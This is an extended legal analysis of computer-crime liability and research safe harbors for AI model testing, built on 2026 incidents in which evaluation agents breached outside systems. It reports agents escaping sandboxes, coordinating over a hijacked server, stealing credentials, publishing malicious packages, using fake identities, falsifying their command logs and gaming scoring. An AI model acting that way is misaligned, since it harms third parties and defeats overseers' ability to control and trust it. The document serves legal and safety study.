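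A prosecutor would answer that, under the last part of the definition, the research must benefit the class of machines or services to which the accessed computer belongs. Someone who breaks into a router to study it learns about routers, whereas an evaluator learns about the model and did not plan to study the company's server. The prosecutor's reading is better, because the parts of the definition fit together only if the accessed computer is an example of what the researcher is studying. The lab could say that knowing what AI attackers can do protects every online service, but that argument would cover almost any intrusion by an AI agent if someone wrote up the results.

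The lab's position on harm is stronger. The activity has to be "designed" to avoid harm, so the plan matters more than the outcome, and an accident does not automatically disqualify it. Using a practice network closed to the outside world is a plan to avoid harm. OpenAI could make this argument most easily, because its agents had to break out. Anthropic and Irregular meant to isolate their agents but did not check that they had succeeded. AISI chose an open connection, so it would have to rely on its belief that the agents would not attack outsiders.

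The prosecutor could point out that the evaluators had switched off safeguards and that Anthropic's prompts did not limit where the agent could search, which left only a single barrier to prevent harm. The strength of this argument depends on how much reason the evaluator had to trust that barrier, so it could differ between two tests with the same outcome.

The lab's use of the information could also help its case. According to Cohen and colleagues, two of the three organizations in Anthropic's incidents had not noticed the intrusions, so the company's notice gave them useful information. But Anthropic found the intrusions only when it reviewed old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure. Informing a victim later is a good reason for leniency, though it does not show that the evaluator entered the server to help.

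In most cases, whether the lab was doing research would not decide the outcome. If nobody at the lab knew that the agent had reached an outsider's system, the prosecutor cannot meet the manual's separate knowledge requirement, and the lab does not need to prove that it was doing research. If somebody did know and let the agent continue, the lab would find it hard to claim that it had designed the test to avoid harm. The definition of research might matter in a narrow case between the two. For example, an engineer could see the agent inside a stranger's server and let it run for ten more minutes to record how it got in, so that the lab can warn the owner. She would have a plausible claim to good faith, although a prosecutor could reply that she should have stopped the agent at once and used the logs she already had.

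The policy could still be a useful model for a new one, because prosecutors can promise not to charge intrusions into any system, regardless of who owns it. The department would have to add AI model testing to the permitted purposes. It would also need conditions that an evaluator can check in advance, such as proof that the network is isolated, because a standard based on "any harm" is hard to apply to an agent built to attack. Strangers would bear the risk of tests they never agreed to, but this objection is weaker if the promise covers only criminal charges and leaves the affected organization free to sue.

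### The clauses of a private safe harbor

Many companies invite outsiders to look for flaws in their systems. A vulnerability disclosure policy sets the rules for searching and for reporting the results, and a bug bounty adds payment for useful reports. HackerOne, which runs such programs for other organizations, advises them to include "a clear, unambiguous statement" that they consider good-faith research authorized. In its guide to safe harbors, HackerOne gives the reason as legal uncertainty, including doubt about whether a researcher's access to personal data would count as a reportable breach.

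The most important clause authorizes the research. The owner's permission removes an element of the CFAA offense, which protects the researcher from prosecutors as well as from the owner. An owner who only promises not to sue gives up its own claim but leaves prosecutors free to act.

Standard terms such as those of disclose.io add three further clauses. The owner promises not to sue under the DMCA if the researcher bypasses a technical lock. It also waives any terms of use that would forbid the research, but only for that purpose. If someone else takes legal action against the researcher, the owner will make it known that the researcher followed the policy. That statement may help as evidence, but the clause is not an indemnity, so the researcher still has to pay any legal fees and damages.

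The disclose.io terms also cover "accidental, good-faith violations" of the policy, so an honest mistake need not end the protection. This is about as close as standard wording comes to addressing an AI agent that goes outside the authorized scope. But a system's owner can forgive only mistakes that affect its own rights. HackerOne warns researchers in the model text of its Gold Standard Safe Harbor, introduced in 2022, that an organization cannot authorize research on a third party's infrastructure and that the organization's promise does not bind third parties.

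Owners can also narrow the protection. IBM (2025) adopted most of the Justice Department's definition but left out the correction of flaws, so IBM's version covers only testing and investigation. It also requires researchers to avoid harm to IBM, as well as to individuals and the public. HackerOne tells researchers to ask before they do anything borderline, and to look to common practice in the field if they and the organization disagree about good faith. Asking first suits a person who is deciding what to try next, but someone who leaves an agent running overnight would have to make it recognize a borderline step and wait.

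### Protection for people who test AI models

The terms of these promises were developed for ordinary software, and it is unclear whether testing a chatbot counts as hacking. Albert and colleagues studied prompt injection, in which someone writes an input that makes a model act against its designer's intentions. They argued that "a reasonable case can be made" that such attacks violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), even when the person is testing security in good faith.

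Much of Albert and colleagues' analysis depends on how courts would apply the "gates" test from *Van Buren* to an AI model, which has no obvious files or folders. A user's prompt typically passes through a safety filter, and the application then combines it with hidden instructions from the provider. If a court treated the filter as a closed gate, a user who used a prompt to get around it could be liable. They accept that narrower readings are possible and consider whether the First Amendment protects prompts as speech. They want Congress to limit the liability of good-faith researchers.

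*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) takes the opposite view, arguing that it "seems a stretch" to call it hacking when a user persuades a model to answer a forbidden question, because the user has not stolen a password or broken through a restriction in code. This argument is more convincing when the model only answers the question than when it reveals another customer's records. The paper also argues that if someone uses an AI system to hack a different website, the hacking may violate the CFAA, but the use of the AI does not. In an evaluation, a lab's permission for itself and its partner to test its model therefore does not authorize access to an outsider's server.

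Independent researchers do not have that permission. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during research in the public interest. Most of the companies' safe harbors covered only conventional security problems, such as unauthorized access to accounts. Anthropic and Meta also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

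Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments for companies, one legal and one technical. A company making the legal commitment would promise not to sue and would adopt the usual clauses on authorization, copyright, terms of use and support. A company making the technical commitment would try not to suspend the accounts of good-faith researchers, and would offer an appeal if it did. The company would not be the final judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Researchers would have to justify their conduct afterward, in court if necessary, and anyone who had broken the rules would lose the protection.

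OpenAI extended its safe harbor to research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also supported the idea, noting that more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed a letter calling for it. A 2025 sequel by some of the same researchers, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, called for standard reports of flaws in AI systems and a way to share them with all affected companies.

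None of these protections was meant for the tests that went wrong in 2026. Longpre and colleagues limited their proposal to outsiders who test publicly released models, and expressly excluded pre-release testing and testing by a company's own staff. They acknowledged that companies can waive only civil claims, and asked governments to deal with criminal liability. They also described the safe harbor as "indemnifying" research, but their model clauses contain no promise to pay anyone's losses or legal costs.

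HackerOne published its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20, 2026, describing it as a shared standard that gives researchers clear authorization to test AI systems (HackerOne, 2026). Ilona Cohen, the company's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that it builds on the Justice Department's policy and on the Gold Standard. Its main addition is protection for research into unintended behavior and outputs, which might not count as traditional security flaws. An organization that adopts it permits researchers to test its AI, but cannot authorize that AI to enter anyone else's computers.

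More recent proposals cover professional evaluators but keep the same boundary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would protect auditors from lawsuits and account suspensions if they follow disclosed rules, do not take sensitive data and avoid conduct that independently breaks the law. An evaluator whose agent copied a third party's files would fail the data condition and would also have to show that its conduct was lawful. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests putting a safe harbor in the contract between the lab and the evaluator, limited to work within the agreed scope. Such a clause can settle whether the lab may sue the evaluator, but an outside organization whose systems the agent accessed did not sign the contract and keeps all its claims.

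A private safe harbor might apply to a stray agent if the company it enters happens to have one, which is plausible. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the developer of an automated testing tool, counted 590 programs visible to a logged-in researcher on HackerOne alone. An evaluator could argue that the company had invited anyone to test its systems and had promised to forgive accidents. But the evaluator would have to show that the agent entered a system the company had listed for testing, left other people's data alone and was doing research on the company's security. The evaluator would also have to report the flaw promptly, which it cannot do if it finds the intrusion in old logs months later.

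### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 a dispute arose over AI agents that Cathedral, a security startup, had deliberately aimed at Anthropic. Four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that the agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) reported in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that Cathedral ran the test under Anthropic's authorized disclosure program and that its agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal Slack messages.

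Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. It told the *Washington Post* that Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software (Tangermann, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, 2026). Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the program's rules and of not disclosing everything it had done (*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统*, 2026). Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with best practice.

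Longpre and colleagues drew a list of researchers' duties from existing security programs, and those duties show why an agent makes such a disagreement more likely.

| Duty | What the researcher must do | Why it is harder with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Test only the listed systems | The agent may follow a connection into a system that nobody listed |
| Harm | Avoid disrupting systems or destroying data | The agent can run a harmful command before anyone reads it |
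| Privacy | Stop on finding other people's data, report it and delete all copies | Someone has to notice the data while the agent is working |
| Disclosure | Report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential, usually for 90 days | The researcher may have to reconstruct the agent's actions from logs |

Scope is the most difficult of these in Cathedral's case, because the agents got in through other companies' products. Anthropic can open its own accounts and data to researchers, but if a flaw was on a server that a vendor runs, the vendor also has to agree. *Power Ventures* supports this, since the users' consent did not replace Facebook's. A vendor that never joined Anthropic's program would be in much the same position as the organizations whose systems stray agents entered during evaluations. The reports do not name the vendors, so it is unclear whether any of them had its own safe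 harbor.

Whether Cathedral met its privacy and disclosure duties depends on facts that logs could settle. Cathedral could use them to show when its agents first encountered confidential material and how soon a person stopped them. If the agents then went on to read salary records and Slack messages, "minimum" access is difficult to defend. If Cathedral left actions out of its report because it had not noticed them, the omission may be innocent, but Anthropic would have good reason to want protection to depend on a complete log.

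A prosecutor applying the 2022 policy might also ask whether Cathedral acted "solely" to test security. It sells security tools, investors have valued it at $1.4 billion, and it gained publicity by breaking into a famous company. A commercial motive alone should not disqualify it, since bug bounty hunters also work for money and the policy would otherwise protect few people. The test also produced useful findings. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the *Post* and concluded that the researchers had found significant problems.

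Cathedral chose Anthropic as its target, so it could hardly deny that it intended the access, and its defense depends on whether it followed the terms of the permission. A lab whose agent accidentally enters a stranger's server during an evaluation has no permission, so its defense depends on not having intended the access.

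## Who accesses a computer when an agent acts, November 2025 to August 2026

The access offenses in the CFAA apply only if a person accessed a computer. In most earlier cases everyone knew who that was, and the parties argued about whether that person had permission. With an AI agent, one party may supply the model, another may give it a task, and the software picks each step, so people can disagree about who accessed the computer.

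On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit decided *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, a case about who accesses a computer when an AI agent acts. Judge Milan Smith (2026) noted that courts had so far said little or nothing about who is responsible for AI agents. The dispute concerned online shopping, not model testing. But federal trial courts in California must follow the Ninth Circuit, so lawyers on both sides will cite the decision if an affected organization sues a lab there under the CFAA.

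### The shopping agent and Amazon's objection

Perplexity, an AI startup, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. Comet runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The Assistant can also work inside the user's password-protected Amazon account.

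Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store, and it repeated this after the launch. The companies mainly fought over identifying the Assistant. Browsers send websites a short text called the user-agent string, which describes the software making the request. Perplexity decided not to use a string that would have identified the Assistant and allowed Amazon to block it. Amazon initially blocked the Assistant anyway, and the companies dispute whether Perplexity then knowingly altered the string.

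Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and California's § 502, and asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies during a case. To get one, a claimant normally has to show that it will probably win. Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California indicated that the decision was close, but granted the injunction on March 9, 2026. According to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, she banned the agent from Amazon.com and told Perplexity to destroy the data Comet had obtained there.

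Judge Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. She relied on *Power Ventures*, in which a letter from Facebook had overridden the consent of its users. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied that reasoning to AI agents before. She also accepted that Amazon had passed the $5,000 threshold for loss, because its employees had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet.

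Her written order was short and assumed that Perplexity was the one entering the accounts. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the lawyer Kieran McCarthy (2026) recalled calling the order "a shockingly poor effort". The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction within days and heard the appeal on June 11. The judges seemed skeptical of Perplexity at the hearing and struggled with both sides' arguments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026). They ruled in Perplexity's favor eight weeks later.

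### How the Ninth Circuit reasoned

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The judges read "whoever" to mean a person, citing a dictionary and a federal definition that includes corporations. They treated the Assistant as a tool, however advanced it was. Since the software could not be the one who accessed Amazon's computers, the court asked whether Perplexity had used it to do so.

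The judges took the meaning of "access" from *Van Buren*, in which the Supreme Court had described it as entering a computer system or a part of one, such as a folder or database. Perplexity argued that it had never entered anything, and compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser. Safari can fill in a shopper's address and card number, it said, but nobody thinks that Apple has visited the store. Amazon replied that Safari does not decide where to click, whereas the Assistant acted autonomously under the direction of Perplexity's servers, so its acts belonged to Perplexity.

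The judges based their decision on the route of the traffic, adopting a description from a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others. In that description, the browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant then analyzes the displayed page and may consult Perplexity's servers, which never contact Amazon's directly. In the court's view, the user accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity did not gain entry when its servers received screenshots and sent back instructions.

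The court conceded that earlier cases were imperfect guides. In *Power Ventures*, it had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and then discussed permission at length, so the judges could rule for Perplexity without overruling that case or deciding whether Amazon's refusal outweighed its customers' consent. They also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), which concerned a browser extension that copied data Facebook had already sent to its users. The trial court there had declined to find liability, but the extension only collected data passively, whereas the Assistant moves around the site.

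Judge Smith also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve a real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The rule applies in civil CFAA cases too, because the same words define the crime. If Perplexity were an intruder, a prosecutor could accuse its customers of conspiring with it or helping it. The court doubted that Congress wanted to expose ordinary shoppers to that risk.

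Amazon's California claim failed for the same reason. Section 502 defines access more broadly and also covers a person who "causes" it, but the court held that the user was still the person responsible. This is the least convincing part of the opinion, because two people can cause the same event and the judges did not explain why Perplexity, whose servers sent the instructions, was not also a cause.

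### What the court left open

The decision concerned only a preliminary injunction, so the court was predicting who would win on the evidence so far. The judges limited the holding to "access" under the two hacking statutes, as applied to the Assistant on Amazon.com. They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort and did not review the finding on loss. Amazon can still set rules for its customers through its terms of service.

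The judges also left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that would count as accessing Amazon's servers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) concludes that a company runs more risk if its agent has greater autonomy or if its own servers contact the website. The point about servers follows directly from the court's reasoning, but the one about autonomy is less certain. The judges mentioned control, and an agent that depends less on its user may also be harder for its maker to control.

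On August 18, the date given by FindLaw legal writer Kit Yona, Amazon asked for a rehearing before 11 of the court's judges. It pointed out that a user may say only "order paper towels", after which Perplexity's system picks Amazon, logs in with the stored password and clicks through the pages. Amazon argued that such a user never chose to visit its store. A trade group for software companies supported the request, complaining of "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for the agent's actions (MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026)).

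On September 10 the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban, so the August decision stands (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The court had sent the case back to Judge Chesney, and more evidence about Perplexity's control over the Assistant could still change the result.

### Two theories of borrowed permission

In *AI Agents and the CFAA*, Orin Kerr (2026) commented on the case on June 19, before the decision, focusing on permission. He favors a test from the law of agency, under which a person given a password by an account holder may use it only while acting on the account holder's behalf. Kerr once gave his assistant the password to an email account so that she could collect his students' assignments, and he wrote that, legally, "she was me". He contrasts this with a man named Rich, who paid a customer's employee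 for a password to the LendingTree website and used it to make money for himself. Kerr considers that no better than using a stolen password.

Under this test, the Assistant would seem to share the shopper's permission as long as it does what the shopper asked. Kerr also doubted whether an Amazon login is the kind of "gate" the Supreme Court had in mind in *Van Buren*. Many shops require an account mainly to keep track of customers, while the earlier cases involved private messages or a police database.

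In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, a commentary written after the ruling for the digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Zefang (Jeff) Wu agrees that Perplexity should win but objects to making the result depend on where the software runs. AI companies are moving agents onto their own machines, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already works on its own virtual computer. If the route of the traffic decides who accessed a website, one of two identical purchases could be lawful and the other a federal crime, and the shopper could not tell which.

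Wu would instead have courts ask whose task the agent was carrying out. If it was the user's, they would presume that the agent had the user's authorization, wherever it ran. The website could rebut the presumption by showing that the provider had used the session for its own purposes. Disguising the Assistant to get past Amazon's block would not be enough to rebut it, because the customer's password was still valid and Amazon objected only to her choice of tool.

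One difficulty with the test is that the website never sees the instruction that defines the errand. Wu answers that the website can study the requests reaching its servers and obtain the rest through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence. This is workable for a company of Amazon's size but much less so for a small shop. Still, the test explains *Power Ventures* better than the route of the traffic does, because Power was using its members' accounts to advertise itself.

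### Applying the ruling to an evaluation

Two facts protected Perplexity: a customer had asked for the task, and the customer's computer stood between the agent and the outside server. Neither is true of an evaluation. In OpenAI's test, the agents reached the internet through OpenAI's own systems, according to IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*. Cohen and colleagues published their alert on that incident the day before the Ninth Circuit ruled, so they could not consider the decision.

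The ruling suggests that the operator, the party that sets the task and runs the machines, accesses the computer. If software cannot be "whoever", a court has to look for the person using it, and here the operator fills both the shopper's role and Perplexity's. California's wording fits the operator even better, since without a shopper the operator is the obvious person to have caused the access.

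A lab could reply that no person accessed the server. A user who tells the Assistant to buy a lamp on Amazon wants it to enter Amazon, while an evaluator wanted the agent to attack a practice machine. On this view, the software entered the stranger's server on its own, and software is not a person. The rule of lenity would help the lab, because the statute does not specify who accesses a computer when software picks the target.

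This argument is probably too broad, because a thief could tell an agent to make him rich, leave the method to the software and claim to have entered nothing. The courts did not accept anything like that from Robert Morris, who never chose the individual machines his worm reached. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) asks how OpenAI's case differs from the worm, which was also an experiment that escaped. On the question of who entered the computers, it hardly differs. The lab's point is much stronger when applied to the separate requirement that the access be intentional.

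Amazon's paper-towel example would help a claimant against a lab. If the shopper accesses Amazon even when the Assistant picked the store, then a person can access a computer without having chosen it. An evaluator who tells an agent to find a flag is in much the same position as the shopper. The Ninth Circuit did not discuss such open-ended requests, so a claimant could offer this argument only as an extension of the ruling.

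The operator is harder to identify when a lab and a partner share the work. The table assumes the model itself runs on the lab's servers.

| Arrangement | Who sets the task | Whose computers contact the outsider | Who most plausibly accesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab runs the whole test | Lab | Lab's | Lab |
| The partner hosts the test with the lab's prompt | Lab | Partner's | Lab, partner or both |
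| The partner runs its own test on the lab's model | Partner | Partner's | Partner |

In the last arrangement, the lab is in much the same position as Perplexity. The lab's servers receive the output of each step and return the next command, but only the partner's computers contact the outsider. A lab that had only supplied a model to AISI could therefore cite the ruling in its defense. The ruling would be harder to cite if the lab had also written the prompt, as Anthropic did in the tests with Irregular, because the lab would then have set the task.

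Neither Kerr's nor Wu's theory of borrowed permission would protect the operator of a stray agent. Both start with an account holder who was allowed in and ask whether someone else may use the account holder's permission. A stray agent has no such permission to use, and if it logs in with a password it found, its position is the same as Rich's or worse. Wu also relies on the agency-law view that software is an instrument, so a lab that accepted Wu's theory could not argue that its agent had acted on its own.

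## The evaluations that reached outside systems, April to August 2026

Most of the facts a court would need to decide who operated an agent and what its operator knew have so far come from the organizations that ran the tests. OpenAI disclosed its incident on July 21, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three on July 30, and AISI disclosed its own on August 4. All three had an interest in describing their conduct favorably, though each also made admissions that a claimant could use. An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian Medicare portal in June, and California has alleged 80 or more losses of control.

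### OpenAI's warnings before July

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a given software weakness into a working attack. One, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a public model. The other was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release and had trained to persist at long tasks and work with other agents. OpenAI switched off its usual classifiers and ran the test in its own research environment, so it was both the developer and the evaluator.

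The agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they could install software packages through a server running Artifactory. They were instructed to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. These details come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a joint review by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

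OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, shows that agents had been getting around the isolation of its test environment since May. That makes it hard to accept the company's description of the environment in July as "highly isolated". During training runs in May, agents began leaving notes for one another on the Artifactory server, and by May 26 some had used the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using this improvised message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access.

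On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the server. The next day, a security tool alerted staff that something was scanning the research network. They traced the scan to the ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

The activity continued until the agents' traffic crashed the server on July 4. Responders then discovered the administrator-level takeover and shut the server down. They rebuilt it without the shared password the agents had exploited, blocked the routes they knew about, and reported the flaw to JFrog, the maker of Artifactory. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8.

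The June 27 alert, which a claimant would probably cite first, concerned scanning inside OpenAI's own network, so it does not show that anyone knew an agent had entered an outsider's computer. The sightings in late May are more relevant because they involved the internet. However, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the leaders of the July response did not understand the significance of the message board and the agents' communication. If that is right, the relevant knowledge was spread across several teams.

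The decision to restart on July 7 seems harder to defend. By then, responders knew that agents in the same evaluation had taken over the server that was supposed to limit their access. OpenAI can point out that the agents escaped the second time through a different, previously unknown flaw. But the first flaw had also been unknown, so the company had recent evidence that its agents could find new ones.

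OpenAI has conceded that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It also reported that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI already used this kind of monitoring on its internal coding agents but had focused less on research runs. A claimant could therefore argue that a suitable precaution existed at the time.

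### What OpenAI's agents reached

Before the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, they took control of another outsider's application on July 9. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running the application without a login requirement. The agents used it as a base for later activity. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised.

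On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset. Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for the company's databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging system. They also changed one private code repository, but none of the changes reached Hugging Face's live systems.

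Some of the data belonged to Hugging Face's users. The agents downloaded a private file from one user's account and copied private data into public datasets, in at least one case after encrypting it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported no tampering with public models or datasets. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Its response costs are of the kind that count as loss under the CFAA.

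On July 28, OpenAI added to its first announcement, saying that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident. The agents relayed traffic through one account, apparently the Modal customer's, stored data in another, and only read information in the other two. OpenAI had also found that its agents had entered a few accounts during other evaluations.

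### How long the intrusion lasted and who found it

Published figures for the length of the intrusion range from a weekend to several days because they measure different things. Hugging Face first wrote that the attacker had moved through its systems "over a weekend". Its later technical timeline put the attacker's time inside its infrastructure at roughly two and a half days, as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. That fits OpenAI's dates of July 11 to 13.

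The same timeline covers about 17,600 actions over about four and a half days, from July 9 to July 13. This longer period includes an earlier stage in which the agents worked through other parties' systems, according to the passage quoted by Schneier on Security. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* combined the action count for the longer period with the length of the shorter one, reporting 17,600 actions in two and a half days. The shorter period is the relevant one for Hugging Face's own losses, but the Modal customer's dispute with OpenAI would start on July 9.

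The companies also gave different impressions of who had discovered the intrusion. Hugging Face wrote that its own monitoring had flagged it. OpenAI described the break-in in its July 21 announcement and then added that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had caught its agents attacking Hugging Face.

OpenAI's August report supports Hugging Face's account. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. On July 19, an alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's network, but at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped the ExploitGym runs, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off.

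On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that this is how OpenAI learned its own agents were responsible. By then, according to The Decoder, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI discovered the activity on its own network, but Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion into its systems without OpenAI's help.

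### The METR and Redwood review

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They took no payment but used free computing credits worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The internal research model accounted for around 95% of the agents involved.

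The agents often recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One called it "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. OpenAI had first said the agents were looking for the test's solutions, but the reviewers concluded that most were looking for clues about how the test would be scored, so that they could fool the scoring system. Either way, the agents were trying to pass the test, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted them to attack Hugging Face.

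The review is of limited use on foreseeability because its agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's response. It did identify conditions that made cheating more likely. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks searched widely for alternatives. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, let some run for days, and gave them a shared server through which they could find one another.

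According to OpenAI's figures, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An evaluator could have checked for impossible tasks in advance. Predicting that hundreds of agents would organize a joint attack on another company would have been much harder, though a claimant may only need to show that some kind of intrusion was foreseeable.

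The reviewers also thought that the missing classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not test this.

A court would have to treat the transcripts with some care, because agents had developed ways to falsify the record of the commands they ran. The reviewers found signs of this in about 7% of the transcripts, and all the examples they saw were small tests. There was also so much material that the reviewers had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for much of their analysis. They found mistakes in its work and could not rule out deliberate deception. Hugging Face's own logs are therefore a valuable separate record of what happened on its systems.

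### Anthropic and Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Anthropic found six runs in which a model had entered real organizations' systems. The runs made up three incidents, the earliest in April, and all involved test environments belonging to Irregular.

According to Anthropic, neither company knew the connection was open until the review in July, although the prompt said there was no internet access. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two, but its July disclosure did not explain what each had expected the other to do. That is the most important missing fact for dividing responsibility between them.

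In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It took credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In every run, the model's reasoning eventually identified the system as real, but the model did not stop. Twice it concluded the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, planned in one run to upload a malicious package to the public registry for Python packages. It wrote in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed the concern, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. It also tried to obtain money for a phone number so that it could open the accounts it needed.

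The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials taken from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Anthropic counted the security company as one of three affected organizations, so the count may leave out the owners of the other 14 systems, who could also have had to investigate and clean up.

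The third, an internal model used for research tests, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later identified the machine as unrelated to the exercise and therefore real, and stopped without human intervention. Anthropic welcomed this but acknowledged that the model should have stopped sooner.

The newest of the three models behaved best, which Anthropic saw as a possible trend, but it warned that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. For liability, it may matter more that the transcripts recorded the models' doubts in plain language while nobody was reading them. A person watching the Opus runs could have seen the model identify a real company and ended the test.

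Anthropic began its review on Thursday, July 23, and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By Friday it had identified all three incidents, the earliest of which had gone unnoticed for about three months. On Monday, July 27, it notified Irregular and sent notices to the affected organizations, though it was still trying to reach one of the three when it published its account on July 30.

Irregular's *Emergent cyber behavior when AI agents become offensive threat actors*, which was online by March 2026, warned before the incidents that an AI agent "can act as an agentic threat actor". A claimant could use this to show that Irregular understood the general danger. But the warning was about agents in everyday use by organizations, and it is not evidence that anyone at Irregular suspected an open connection in its own test environment.

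### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing practice network with a new one. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test, all between July 25 and July 28. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent files and messages to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

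AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it reported that some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. It also acknowledged that several attempts had nearly succeeded and that only people's vigilance had stopped them. One member of the public opened the suspicious code, but in an isolated environment. GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that the agents had violated its terms.

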